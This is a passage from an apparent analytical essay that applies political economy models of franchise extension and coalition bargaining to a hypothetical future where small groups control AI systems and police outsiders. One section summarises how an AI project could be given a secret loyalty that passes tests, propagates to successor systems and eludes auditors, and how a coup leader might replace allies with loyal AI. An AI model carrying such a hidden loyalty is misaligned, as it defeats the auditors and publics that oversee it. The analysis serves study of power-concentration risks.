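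If a revolution would be worth $5,000, the elite can prevent it with transfers alone in the second case but not in the first. Future payments are credible when the threat of revolution is frequent but hard to believe when it is rare, so in the first case the elite has to offer the vote instead. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist party, built a welfare state without extending the franchise.

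The exact line between when the elite chooses transfers and when it chooses the vote needs some caution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) returned to the paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, identifies the result at issue as the first proposition, which sets out that line.

The account also treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by assuming that rebels could deny the spoils to anyone who did not take part. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that treating the poor as one player leaves the elite no way to buy off only some of them.

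If AI policing permanently removed the threat of revolt, this explanation for sharing power would no longer apply. The elite would pay nothing and offer no vote in every period. It would still have difficulty making believable promises, but it would have no reason to make any.

Suppose AI policing almost always worked but failed for a few weeks every few decades. Outsiders could revolt during a failure, and would know that any transfers offered then would stop when the systems recovered. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, even this rare threat would force the elite to offer a share of power during the failure. The same applies to the years before automated policing is complete, if outsiders can see that they will soon be unable to revolt.

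However, the vote might not work as a commitment in those conditions. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take it back. They accept that coups happen, but argue that it is hard to exclude people again once they have the vote and have formed parties. Much of that difficulty presumably comes from people's ability to resist, which AI policing would remove. Controllers who had promised elections during an outage could ignore the results afterwards. Outsiders would have reason to believe a promise only if it gave them some control over the AI systems, such as keys that the old controllers could not cancel.

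### Welfare without a say

Gallagher and Hanson have two objections to selectorate theory's treatment of autocracies. The first is that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model combines all public goods into a single quantity. In the model, a leader who builds schools and clinics must also provide more of the coordination goods that help people overthrow her. In practice, governments can provide one without the other. Bueno de Mesquita drew this distinction in a 2005 article with George Downs, but the model does not include it.

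China's response to mass unemployment is an example of the combination the model rules out. According to Gallagher and Hanson, state-owned enterprises laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, and many observers expected widespread unrest. Workers went on strike and demonstrated, but no labour protest spread across regional boundaries. The government often paid protesting workers the wages and pensions it owed them while arresting their leaders. It also expanded unemployment insurance and a minimum-income guarantee.

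South Korea and Taiwan had earlier repressed organised labour while investing in education and infrastructure. Acemoglu and Robinson add that both countries redistributed land in response to the threat of communist revolution, and did not become democracies until much later.

Separating coordination goods from other public goods greatly changes the model's results. Suppose that only coordination goods affect a revolt's chance of success, and that they contribute nothing to welfare or production. The leader with 300 supporters could then keep providing 384 units of other public goods if she restricted the press and public meetings enough to reduce the chance of a successful revolt from 87 to 62 percent. Everyone outside her coalition would still have no say, but their welfare would stay at 19.6 instead of falling to 15.3.

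A government of AI controllers could follow the same policy more thoroughly. It might pay every outsider a generous income, provide excellent medical care and monitor all their conversations. The income and care would reduce outsiders' desire to revolt, and the monitoring would reduce their chance of success. Outsiders could be well fed, healthy and politically powerless for as long as the controllers thought the payments worthwhile.

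The East Asian cases do not show that the payments would continue without a threat. Gallagher and Hanson explain these cases partly by the dangers the governments faced, such as rebellion and invasion, and partly by their lack of natural resources. Without oil revenue, the rulers needed productive workers. AI controllers with secure revenue and effective policing would have neither reason to look after outsiders.

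Gallagher and Hanson's second objection, that who belongs to a coalition matters at least as much as its size, may be more important in that situation. The theory's measures give China, Vietnam and North Korea the same W and S for nearly the whole period the data cover, although China and Vietnam grew rapidly while North Korea remained poor. The measures also imply that the Philippines should have grown faster than Taiwan and South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly.

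On this account, Deng Xiaoping and his allies changed who belonged to China's ruling group without greatly changing its size. They brought in more provincial officials who gained from market reform. Reformist leaders in Vietnam divided provinces in a way that gave supporters of reform a larger share of the Central Committee.

These rulers did not have to be altruists, because officials and industrialists could benefit from a growing economy that employed millions of people. AI controllers would gain much less from outsiders' prosperity, so outsiders would depend more on controllers who cared about them for their own sake. Such controllers could help outsiders a lot at moderate cost. In the worked example, spending another 110 of the 1000 on public goods would more than double outsiders' welfare, from 0.50 to 1.16. If the leader needed the support of controllers who wanted this, spending the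 money on outsiders could keep those controllers loyal.

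## What a rival faction gains or loses by bringing outsiders in

Outsiders might also gain from controllers who care nothing for them. A faction of controllers that expected to lose a struggle over who should lead might seek the outsiders' help. It would do so to win, whether or not the leader wanted cheaper supporters.

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, described American politics in similar terms. He argued that if Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry joins in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. Confining a conflict to a few people can settle its outcome in advance, because the balance of forces is known. The losers of a private conflict therefore try to make it public. He later wrote that "it is the weak who want to socialize conflict", a line that Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka quote in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*.

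Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and said that nobody could prove it. It also requires that losers can appeal to a public authority with enough power to intervene. In the assumed world, controllers who are losing have no such authority above them, because the controllers are the government. They could turn only to outsiders, who might be unable to help.

### When an offer is worth making

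Suppose two factions compete to install the next leader. The winner takes a prize worth R and the loser gets nothing. The weaker faction wins with chance q under the present rules, and with chance q′ if outsiders count. It promises outsiders a total of T, which it will owe only if it wins. Without the offer it can expect qR, so the offer pays when

q′(R − T) > qR

or, rearranged, when T is less than R(1 − q/q′).

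This example uses invented numbers and is not a published model. Let R be 1000 and q′ be 0.5. A faction with a 0.1 chance under the present rules can expect 100, so it would gain by offering outsiders any amount below 800. A faction with a 0.4 chance can expect 400, so it could offer at most 200. Weaker factions can therefore offer more, because they give up a smaller expected payoff when they bring outsiders in.

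If outsiders cannot change the odds, q′ equals q and the ceiling is zero, so no positive offer is worthwhile, however large the prize. Multiplying AI revenue by a hundred would raise the first faction's ceiling from 800 to 80,000 but leave a ceiling of zero unchanged.

The ceiling depends as much on what happens to the losers as on the prize. If the losing faction kept 500, the 0.1 faction's ceiling would fall from 800 to 400, because it would have less reason to avoid defeat. If losing were worth −1000, as bad as winning was good, the ceiling would be 1600, more than the whole prize. A faction facing prison or death might therefore promise outsiders everything it stood to win.

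These ceilings are the most a faction would offer, and outsiders might get much less. If only one faction wanted their help, it would need to offer only enough to make helping worth the trouble and risk. Outsiders could expect a large offer only if both factions wanted their help.

### The rival's reply

The stronger faction starts with a 0.9 chance of winning, and the weaker faction's offer to outsiders would reduce this to 0.5. The stronger faction could respond by making the same promise. Suppose this leaves outsiders with no reason to prefer either side and returns the weaker faction's chance to 0.1.

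The table shows what each group can expect when the weaker faction offers 400. The last row shows a pact in which neither faction brings in outsiders and the stronger faction pays the weaker one 300.

| | Weaker faction | Stronger faction | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Offer of 400, no match | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Offer of 400, full match | 60 | 540 | 400 |
| Pact with a payment of 300 | 400 | 600 | 0 |

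If the rival matches the bid, the weaker faction is worse off for having bid, because its chance of winning is unchanged but it would owe 400 if it won. Bidding is worthwhile only if the chance of a match is below about 83 percent.

The rival would match this offer, since 540 is better than 500. But if the offer were above about 444, matching it would leave the rival with less than the 500 it expects from an even contest. A weaker faction that knew its rival's calculations would therefore do better with a generous first offer than with a modest one. It could open with 450, which the rival would not match, and expect 275.

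The weaker faction loses this way out if outsiders' support would help it too much. Suppose that support would raise its chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.9. The stronger faction would then match any offer up to about 889, which is also the most the weaker faction could afford. Because the stronger faction would match every offer worth making, the weaker faction would make none. The same is true whenever outsiders' support would give the weaker faction at least as good a chance as the stronger one has now. Outsiders could then decide the contest and still receive nothing, provided that the stronger faction could match offers at once.

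A faction with AI revenue could probably announce the same payment as a rival within minutes. Matching the rival's credibility would be harder, especially if the faction had been repressing outsiders until then. But a ruler who matches an offer can also silence the people who made it first. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives the example of Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party he was outbidding.

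#### Promises and payments in advance

The timing of payment makes a large difference. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two parties that take turns bidding for a majority of votes. In one version, the parties make campaign promises, which only the winner has to honour. In the other, they buy votes in advance, so the losing party also has to pay.

When parties promise voters money, they pay only if they win, so a party can bid even when it will probably lose. The parties raise their bids until one gives up, so the winner promises roughly what winning was worth to the loser, adjusted for which party voters initially preferred. The money goes to voters near the middle, who could support either party. When parties pay voters in advance, a party that expects to be outbid doesn't bid at all, and its rival wins for almost nothing.

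Suppose winning is worth 1000 to one party and 900 to the other, and voters hardly care which wins. Given these results, voters would get promises worth about 900 in the first version and almost nothing in the second.

The same difference appears in the factions' contest. Instead of promising 400 on victory, the weaker faction could pay 200 now. If the rival did not match the bid, the faction would win half the time, so the expected cost would be the same. But if the rival did match, the faction would be 200 worse off than if it had never bid, compared with 40 under the promise. If it has to pay up front, it should bid only if the chance of a match is below 50 percent.

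Dekel and colleagues assume that votes decide the contest and that the winner keeps its promises. AI controllers might have to make both true before outsiders could benefit from the bidding.

#### Pacts between the factions

An unmatched offer of 400 gives outsiders an expected 200, all of which comes from the two factions. The factions could keep that amount by agreeing not to bid for outsiders' support. The stronger faction would gain from paying its rival anything less than 400 to leave outsiders out, and the weaker faction would gain from accepting anything more than 200. The weaker faction would then benefit, instead of the outsiders, from outsiders' ability to affect which faction wins.

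If the stronger faction pays in instalments under the pact, it may stop once its rival can no longer appeal to outsiders. The weaker faction would therefore want to keep that ability, or to receive something valuable at the start, such as control of a data centre.

Still, two small groups of controllers could probably trust each other more easily than a million outsiders could trust either group, because the controllers could watch each other closely and retaliate. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes trusted AI intermediaries that could check whether people were keeping a deal without revealing their secrets to the other side. Such systems might help a faction make believable promises to outsiders, but they would also help the factions agree not to make any.

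### Money or a say

The offers so far have been transfers. A faction could instead promise honest elections, but outsiders might later vote against it. Suppose it expects this to cost 300 if it wins. The offer then pays when

q′(R − T − 300) > qR

The faction with a 0.1 chance can offer at most 500 in transfers, down from 800. The faction with a 0.4 chance would not offer a say even without a transfer, because half of 700 is 350, which is less than the 400 it can already expect.

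Leaders have good reason to fear this loss. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats, on average. The faction's other members might object too, since supporters in a small coalition usually lose when it grows. If the offer drove some of them to the stronger faction, it could lower the chance of winning rather than raise it.

A faction's highest offer might be worth the same to outsiders whether it was 800 in transfers, or 500 in transfers plus a say worth another 300 through later votes. But a faction would rarely want to bid that high. If 50 were enough to secure outsiders' help, it could offer 50 in transfers, whereas giving them a say would cost it 300 before any transfers. It would give them a say only if transfers could not win them over, most likely because they did not believe the payments would last.

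Fear of defeat can change this. If losing were worth −1000 instead of zero, even the faction with a 0.4 chance of winning could give outsiders a say and another 100 in transfers without being worse off.

Where outsiders' votes still count, a faction might try to change what outsiders want instead of making either kind of offer. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can shift public opinion at a cost. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite moves the public more quickly towards a highly polarised split. This is presumably useful to an elite that may change its mind, because a little persuasion can shift the majority either way when the public is evenly divided. A faction that could win a majority by spending 20 on persuasion would not pay 400 in transfers, though its rival could try to persuade the same people.

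### Why outsiders would doubt the promise

Suppose the weaker faction wins with outsiders' help and owes them 400. It would save 400 by refusing to pay, and it may never need their help again.

A challenger in the basic model has a milder version of this problem, since the people who bring him to power have some chance of a lasting place in his coalition. Outsiders who have only been promised money have no such chance. The victorious controllers might not be safe either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a coup leader could later replace everyone who had helped, including the closest allies, with loyal AI systems.

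If outsiders thought they had a one in ten chance of receiving the money, a promise of 400 would be worth only 40 to them. They might also expect punishment if they backed the weaker side and it lost. A promise that the faction could break with little consequence may therefore be too weak to change the odds.

The winner would have a reason to pay if it expected to need outsiders again. Suppose the factions fight the same contest every round, and outsiders never again help a faction that has cheated them. Cheating saves the winner 400 once but lowers its expected gain from each later contest from 300 to 100, because it must fight alone. Paying is better if the faction values a gain in the next contest at least two-thirds as much as the same gain today, after allowing for the chance that there won't be another contest. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's finding that a frequent threat of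 revolution makes promised transfers believable.

But a faction that captured all the AI systems could try to prevent another contest. The more secure a faction would be after winning, the less outsiders should trust what it says beforehand.

States with very powerful AI could face a related problem. Researchers at two AI policy organisations, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (2026), consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. The United States would have a continuing reason to reassure them, because frightened adversaries might take extreme preventive action. A faction has a reason to reassure outsiders only until it wins, unless they could still harm it afterwards.

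*Crisis without Collapse* argues that even a settlement backed by the vote and constitutional social rights takes continuing political work to maintain. In the assumed world, no amount of political work by outsiders could make the controllers respond. Before the faction won, outsiders would need it to give them something it could not later take back.

#### Staged transfers

A faction could pay outsiders in instalments as they helped, so that neither side had to trust the other with much at once. But instalments due after victory are no more believable than a single payment promised for then. If a faction promised ten monthly payments of 40 and expected to win after the sixth, outsiders should count on receiving only the first six, a total of 240.

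Paying outsiders in advance makes the offer more believable to them but riskier for the faction, which loses the money if its rival matches the payment. Advance payment also favours whichever faction has more to spend now. When Dekel and colleagues give the parties fixed budgets, the party with the larger budget wins the advance-payment game at almost no cost. A losing faction may well be losing because it controls fewer of the AI systems, and therefore less of their revenue.

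A written contract might not help. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that courts in common-law countries typically won't enforce contracts over future income, and suggests that some agreements would need private enforcement with the help of AI. Outsiders would then have to consider who would control that AI after the contest.

#### Shares and keys

The faction could give outsiders shares in the company that owns the AI systems, so that they would own a claim on the revenue instead of relying on a promise. But once the winner commanded the police, shares would protect outsiders no better than they protect controllers.

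Outsiders would have more power if they held keys that AI systems need to run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses such an arrangement as a way to give people leverage in an automated economy, similar to the leverage workers now have because they can withhold their labour. Suppose outsiders held the keys to a large part of the computing capacity and nobody could reissue those keys. They could then shut off AI systems if the government stopped paying them, so they would no longer be outsiders.

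A faction could undermine the arrangement by building new data centres that did not need the keys, threatening the keyholders, or buying the keys back. If a million people each held a key, no single key would make much difference, so each holder would have reason to sell for a small sum while hoping that others refused. Dekel and colleagues find the same problem with votes, because someone whose vote will not change the result has no reason to let her political preferences stop her from selling it. They note that shares with voting rights generally trade at about the same price as shares without them, which suggests that people charge very little for a small amount of control.

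Outsiders would therefore be safer if nobody could sell their keys and an organisation used the keys on their behalf. But the organisation's leaders could then become controllers themselves, and the stronger faction could try to bribe them.

#### AI systems that obey a vote

The faction could also build its AI systems to obey whoever won an honest election. This would be its strongest commitment, because the systems would refuse its orders if it lost the next vote. The hardest part might be showing that they would really refuse. *Law Following AI 3* argues that a party will have trouble finding anyone to make an agreement with if it cannot convincingly show that its agents will carry it out.

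Forethought's coup report describes how a person in charge of an AI project might give its systems a secret loyalty. The systems would appear to follow the rules and would pass their tests, while building the same loyalty into their successors. Outsiders would be unlikely to discover the loyalty on their own, and even professional auditors might miss it if they had weaker AI or too little access to the systems and their training data.

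An AI system without a secret loyalty could still face a hard decision in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Forethought asks what the system should do then. A faction that lost an election could dispute the count or change who was eligible to vote, and then tell AI systems that its preferred result was the lawful one.

The rule would also have to cover the other faction's systems, because a promise that bound only the systems the weaker faction controls today would leave out most of what it stands to win. If it won, it would capture machines that were never built to obey a vote, and it might use them to disable or replace the ones that were.

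*Extreme power concentration*, a forum post about how AI might concentrate power, suggests requiring several parties to authorise important actions and using AI systems with different allegiances to check each other. Rivalry between controllers could make this more practical. The stronger faction would have the skill and the motive to expose a secret loyalty in the weaker faction's systems, since exposure would ruin the weaker faction's offer to outsiders. But if the two factions later made a pact, outsiders would lose their best inspectors.

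### When factions would start bidding

Factions would be likely to bid for outsiders' support only if four conditions held together:

- Outsiders could change who won, so that q′ was clearly above q.
- The controllers were divided, could not agree to leave outsiders out, and could not immediately match each other's offers.
- The winner could not easily break its promise.
- Losing was bad enough to justify the cost of the offer and, if the offer included a say, the risk of defeat in later elections.

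The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together because tools that make promises binding would also help the factions make a pact. Bidding would be easiest if a faction could give outsiders something that its rival could neither copy nor take away, such as keys to the faction's own systems.

The first condition might hold if outsiders still did some work that the AI systems needed, could physically damage the systems, or could revolt when automated policing failed. It might also hold if they had a legally valid vote, even without direct control over any machine. Qureshi summarises Hadshar's fear that elections could continue without having much effect, but a division among the controllers might restore some of that effect. Suppose a leader needs ten of the 20 controllers, one faction has eight, the other has seven, and the remaining five want only to be on the winning side. If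 those five expect each other to follow the election result, each has reason to follow it too, and the voters will have chosen the leader. *Extreme power concentration* says that legitimacy helps protect democracies from coups by giving people a point to coordinate around, but notes that this assumes anyone seizing power needs many people to cooperate. It could still work among 20 controllers, as long as neither faction could win without the undecided five.

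## Published models of elites who widen participation without a revolt

The factions in the last section would bring in outsiders only to win a fight with other controllers. Economists have also modelled elites who widen the vote without a threat of revolt. The elites' reasons vary widely across these models, and some reasons make sense only if the people without the vote are workers or taxpayers.

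### Sharing power so that people will work

Jack and Lagunoff (2003), in *Dynamic Enfranchisement*, offer the most general account. In each period of their model, every citizen makes a private decision, such as how much to work or save, or whether to join a revolt. The median voter among those with the vote chooses both a policy, such as a tax rate, and who will have the vote in the next period. This amounts to choosing the next median voter, so widening the vote hands power to a particular person with different preferences.

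Their main result is that today's median voter extends the vote if and only if the resulting change in citizens' private decisions would benefit him on balance. The larger the benefit, the further he extends it.

An invented example shows why a ruler might give up the power to set taxes. His subjects can each do work that costs them 40 in effort and produces 100, so they will work if the tax is below 60 percent. The ruler can promise a tax of 50 percent, but everyone knows that he will take everything once the goods exist, so nobody works and he collects nothing. A merchant would choose 50 percent even after the work was done, and a farmer would choose 10 percent. The ruler therefore does better by letting the merchant decide, as long as he gets some benefit from what the tax pays for, but he has no reason to let the farmer decide, because the lower tax would raise less.

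The merchant may later face the same problem. Suppose a new kind of work costs 70 and produces 100, so people will do it only if the tax is below 30 percent. The merchant might then hand the decision to the farmer. Jack and Lagunoff think sequences like this could explain why the vote has usually spread in stages. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote makes a promise about future policy believable, but here the promise can encourage work as well as prevent a revolution.

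In the assumed world, outsiders' work adds nothing to what AI systems produce, so the ruler has nothing to gain by encouraging it. Jack and Lagunoff conclude that if citizens made no private decisions, no choice of policies could lead the median voter to give up power. Outsiders could still decide to revolt or to sabotage machines, but effective automated policing would make those decisions harmless too, which would completely remove this reason for sharing power.

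The result is limited because the person who decides who can vote in this model also decides policy, so he never needs new voters to get the policy he wants today. Real elites include people who regularly lose arguments with other members and might gain from extra voters even if those voters produced nothing.

### A wider vote to end favours

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) models two parties competing for the elite's votes, each of which can promise either a public good that benefits everyone or cash for particular voters. Promising cash often wins because a party can target just enough voters to win, even when the elite as a whole would be better off with the public good.

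Their simplest example can be illustrated with 200 people who each have one unit of money, only 100 of whom can vote. The public good costs all 200 units and is worth 3 to each person. If the voters instead shared all the money equally, each would get only 2. The first party promises the public good. The second party sees this promise and offers slightly more than 3 to 66 of the voters and nothing to anyone else. It wins 66 to 34.

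If all 200 people can vote, those 66 votes are a minority. Neither party has enough cash to offer most voters more than the public good is worth to them, so both promise to provide it. The 34 voters who used to get nothing now get 3, and the other 66 lose almost nothing. If members of the elite don't know in advance who would receive the cash, they all want to extend the vote.

In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, parties can mix cash with public goods, and voters also care about ideology. Parties give most of the cash to voters who readily change sides, and may give none to voters with firm loyalties. Those who get none benefit when the vote is extended, because a party that must appeal to more people spends more on the public good. They prefer a large extension to a small one, since the extra spending takes no cash from them.

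Whether the elite favours a wider vote depends on how valuable the public good is. When it is valuable enough, most of the budget goes to it, few people receive cash, and a majority of the elite is in favour. When it is worth little, the whole elite is opposed. The whole elite is also opposed when there is no public good, because new voters would then take a share of the cash.

Even a majority in favour of a reform might struggle to secure it. The people who would benefit are the ones whose votes are hardest to win, so parties have little reason to appeal to them. A sufficiently valuable reform passes in a referendum, but if voters can get it only by electing a particular party, they must also be patient enough for the long-run benefit to outweigh their dislike of that party.

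#### Would AI controllers want the same thing?

This argument holds even if outsiders do no work, because only the total amount of money matters in the model, and AI systems could produce it as well as taxpayers could. But the elite must want a public good its members cannot buy for themselves. Lizzeri and Persico had in mind the sewers and clean water of nineteenth-century British cities, where cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones.

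AI controllers might escape a disease like cholera by living far from everyone else, with their own water supply and doctors. They would find it harder to escape a changing climate, an engineered pandemic or AI systems that nobody could control, so they would probably still want a few public goods, some of which could be very expensive.

But a wider vote helps such a small elite only under narrow conditions. Suppose ten controllers have revenue of 1000, and a public good would take all of it. They could split the revenue and have 100 each in cash, so they would prefer the public good only if it were worth more than 100 to each of them. If it were worth more than about 167, which is 1000 divided by six, no party could outbid it for six of the ten controllers, and they would get it without outsiders' votes. A wider vote is therefore useful to them only if the public good is worth between 100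 and about 167 to each controller.

If the public good is worth 150 to each controller, a party can win by promising 160 each to six controllers and nothing to the other four. A controller who doesn't know whether she will be among the six would get 96 on average. That is less than the 150 she would get from the public good, so she has a reason to give outsiders the vote.

Growth in AI revenue would remove that reason. Suppose revenue rises to 10,000 while the public good still costs 1000. Outsiders with the vote would ensure the government provided it, but they would also have a claim on the other 9000. In a country of a million people, an equal share of that money would be less than one hundredth of a unit. A controller would give up an average of 1000 in cash for a public good worth 150 to her. The case for a wider vote is strong only if the public good uses up nearly everything the controllers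 would otherwise divide among themselves.

Ten people could also use a simpler remedy and require all ten to approve the budget, so that nobody could pass a plan that left four of them with nothing. In selectorate theory, this would enlarge the winning coalition without enlarging the selectorate. Britain's electorate numbered in the hundreds of thousands even before the reforms, so it could hardly have required unanimity. Unanimity might work for a handful of controllers, although each could then hold up the budget to demand more.

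Poor outsiders would be particularly unattractive as new voters. Lizzeri and Persico assume that people without the vote respond less to offers of cash than the elite does, so parties won't spend too much of the budget on them. Their argument still holds if the two groups respond equally, but they suspect that an elite able to choose its new voters would pick richer groups over poorer ones, because extra money matters less to the rich. People with no work and no other income would presumably care a great deal about cash, so the controllers would sooner give the vote to outsiders who were already comfortable, such as people living on large savings.

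### Enfranchising people who already agree

Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, assume that new voters favour one party, whereas Lizzeri and Persico assume that they favour neither. Llavador and Oxoby also doubt Lizzeri and Persico's account of politics before reform. If parties had directed their favours to swing voters, those voters should have been the main beneficiaries of the old system, but the landed aristocracy seems to have controlled it and benefited most.

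In their model, the elite consists of landlords and capitalists, who always have the vote, and each group has its own party. A tax on income pays for policies that help industry, such as better infrastructure and education. Landlords want no tax, since they would pay it and get nothing back. Capitalists want a moderate tax, and industrial workers want a higher one because it would raise their wages. Farm workers gain less from industrial growth, so they always want a lower tax than industrial workers, and may want none.

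Before each election, the party in office sets the minimum income a worker needs to vote. Both parties then propose the tax the median voter prefers. Since the policy is the same whichever party wins, the only advantage of office is the power to decide who votes next time.

Suppose there are 15 landlords, 20 capitalists, 25 industrial workers and 40 farm workers, and that the farm workers want no tax. If only the elite votes, the capitalists have a majority and the country gets a positive tax. A landlords' party in office would therefore give everyone the vote, because the landlords and farm workers together outnumber the rest by 55 to 45. It would never extend the vote to only some of the workers, because the industrial workers, who earn more than farm workers, would get the vote first, and they want the highest tax.

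A capitalists' party would admit only 15 industrial workers, enough to balance the 15 landlords and make the median voter a typical capitalist. If it admitted more, the tax would rise above what the typical capitalist wanted. Llavador and Oxoby conclude that conservative governments tend to extend the vote further than liberal ones when they extend it at all. They cite Chile's conservatives, who pushed in 1874 to give the vote to poorer farm workers whose support they expected.

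In this model, workers' political sympathies come from their jobs. If AI did all the work, people would have no wages for either party to raise, and neither party could predict their votes from where they worked.

In Llavador and Oxoby's model, industrial growth raises wages, so more and more workers earn enough to meet a fixed income requirement for voting, a process they call "trickle-down." Wages never fall in the model, but if automation drove them to zero, the same requirement would take the vote away from every worker who had qualified, without any change in the law.

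Outsiders might still share an interest with some of the controllers. Suppose one faction runs the systems that produce food, housing and medicine, while its rival runs weapons and spacecraft. The first faction would presumably gain influence if the government spent more on outsiders, who would want that spending too. The shared interest might not be economic. Llavador and Oxoby note that peasants sometimes voted with their landlords because of religion or loyalty to the king, and that this makes no difference to their argument.

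A shared interest would also make a faction's promises easier to believe. A faction whose own systems produced medicine, for example, would still want the government to buy medicine after winning.

But outsiders might not keep their vote for long. In Llavador and Oxoby's model, each new government can change the income requirement before the next election, so workers can vote only while it suits the party in office. The landlords in the model also accept losing an election because the capitalists changed the electorate, but a faction with most of the weapons might not accept such a loss.

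### Enlargements that lead to further ones

Controllers who would gain from admitting a few new members might refuse because of what those members would do next. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, study how societies change their rules and membership when people anticipate such consequences. They find that people often resist changes that would increase efficiency, because they expect further changes to follow.

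In this example with invented numbers, ten controllers are considering whether to share power with 15 engineers. A majority of the people who hold power can change who will hold it next year. The table shows what each person receives in a year.

| Who holds power | Each controller | Each engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The ten controllers | 5 | 1 |
| The controllers and the engineers | 7 | 4 |
| All residents | 3 | 6 |

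Every engineer would prefer that the controllers share power with them. So would every controller if the arrangement lasted, because the controllers would get 7 a year instead of 5. But the engineers would then be 15 of the 25 people in power, and they would give all residents the vote the following year because they would do better that way. The controllers would get 3 in every year after that. They should therefore refuse to share power unless they value a reward next year at less than half of the same reward this year.

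The controllers could admit nine engineers and keep a majority of ten to nine. But if a single controller sided with the engineers, they would have enough votes to give everyone the vote. So if a leader wanted a larger selectorate, as leaders do in the basic model, her supporters might accept only a few newcomers.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives people would prefer are unstable. Suppose that a general with automated weapons would soon overthrow any government chosen by all residents and leave the engineers with nothing. Engineers who foresaw this would not extend the vote any further, so the controllers could safely admit all 15 engineers. If democracy were easy to overthrow, there might therefore be more power-sharing within a small technical elite, and none with the rest of the population.

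The same kind of reasoning can protect controllers from being expelled. Suppose three controllers run four, three and two data centres. Controllers who together run more than half of the working data centres can expel anyone else and shut down that person's centres. Any two of them could expel the third and divide the revenue. But whichever of them had more data centres would then hold a majority alone and could expel the other. The weaker member of any pair should foresee this and refuse, so all three keep their places. A leader who wanted to cut her coalition from ten to five might meet similar resistance, even from controllers she promised to keep.

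In the example, the controllers considered an enlargement only because it would raise their own rewards from 5 to 7. Engineers might raise those rewards with their skills, but people whose work nobody needed would have to offer something else. If they did, the controllers would have just as much reason to worry about whom the newcomers might admit next.

### Persuading voters instead of paying them

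Where outsiders' votes still count, elites choose between persuasion and concessions based on what each costs. In *Polarization by Design*, the elite needs half the public to support whichever of two policies it wants in a given period, and large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

Suppose the elite values getting its way at 100 each year, and shifting public opinion by x percentage points costs x². The elite will pay for a shift of up to ten points. If 42 percent of the public supports its policy, it will spend 64 to raise support to 50 percent. If only 38 percent does, reaching 50 percent would cost 144, so the elite will give up on the policy.

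The same costs can be used to calculate how far a single elite would go in dividing the public. Suppose that 60 percent of people support the policy it wants this year, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy next year. Overturning the 60 percent majority next year would cost 100. If the elite gives both years equal weight, it does best to spend about 11 now to reduce support for its own policy to about 57 percent, which lowers the cost of a later reversal to about 44. The more certain the elite is that its preferences won't change, the less it gains from doing this.

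#### When two elites compete

Two elites with opposite aims may do the reverse. In the paper's second model, they take turns in power, and only the one in power can shift opinion. If 55 percent of the public supports the ruling elite's policy, its rival could overturn that majority next year by spending 25. The ruling elite can prevent this by spending 25 now to raise support to 60 percent. Its rival would then have to spend 100, the full value of the policy, so it would leave opinion alone. If there is an even chance the ruling elite will still want the same policy next year, this protection is worth 50 to it.

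The paper calls such a position a "semi-lock". It gives voters some protection from being deliberately divided, but cheap persuasion can remove that protection. Suppose AI cuts the cost of any shift in opinion to a quarter. The rival can now afford to move opinion by 20 points, so the ruling elite would need 70 percent support to be safe. Getting there from 55 percent would cost about 56, which is more than that safety is worth. In the paper's simulations over many periods, very cheap persuasion also leads both elites towards an evenly divided public, because neither can stop the other from reversing the shifts it makes.

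#### What happens to concessions

In the model, an elite cannot win support by treating people better, but a concession is easy to add. Suppose the elite with 38 percent support could gain the missing 12 points by paying outsiders 80 a year. At the original cost of persuasion, it would pay them to get this year's policy, since 80 is less than both the 144 that persuasion would cost and the 100 that the policy is worth. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the same shift would cost 36, so the elite would still need outsiders' votes but would no longer pay them anything.

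Persuasion has a further advantage if its effects last. In *Polarization by Design*, opinion stays where the elite has moved it until someone pays to move it again, whereas the elite would have to pay outsiders every year. Even if half of the 12-point shift wore off each year, the elite would spend, at the original cost, 144 on persuasion in the first year and 36 in each later year. Over three years, persuasion would cost 216 and payments 240. An elite that expected to want the same policy for several years might therefore choose persuasion even before AI made it cheaper.

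The paper cites experiments on persuasion by language models as evidence that costs are falling, but it doesn't use them to estimate what it would cost to shift a national majority. For that, researchers would need to know how people's opinions change immediately after a conversation with an AI system, how long the change lasts, and what happens when people also hear from a rival's AI. The model leaves out rivals by assuming that only the elite in power can persuade anyone. Two factions of AI controllers could presumably both address the public at once, and their effects might largely cancel out.

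An AI system might also persuade outsiders more easily that a foreign treaty was a good idea than that their incomes had risen when they had actually fallen. Concessions are therefore most likely to survive where outsiders can easily see whether they are better off, and where a rival faction can remind them before they vote.

If outsiders' votes did not count, controllers would not need to make concessions or win a majority. They might still use persuasion to prevent a revolt, because outsiders decide whether to rebel based on how likely they think they are to succeed. Controllers who convinced outsiders that a revolt would fail could satisfy the revolution constraint without providing more public goods, even if their policing was much weaker than outsiders thought.

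## Laboratory and cross-national tests of the theory

All these models assume that leaders calculate correctly what will keep them in power. In a laboratory, real people can play the leader, and the experimenter can vary how many supporters they need. Statistical studies compare real governments but have to use rough proxies for W and S.

### Experiments with people

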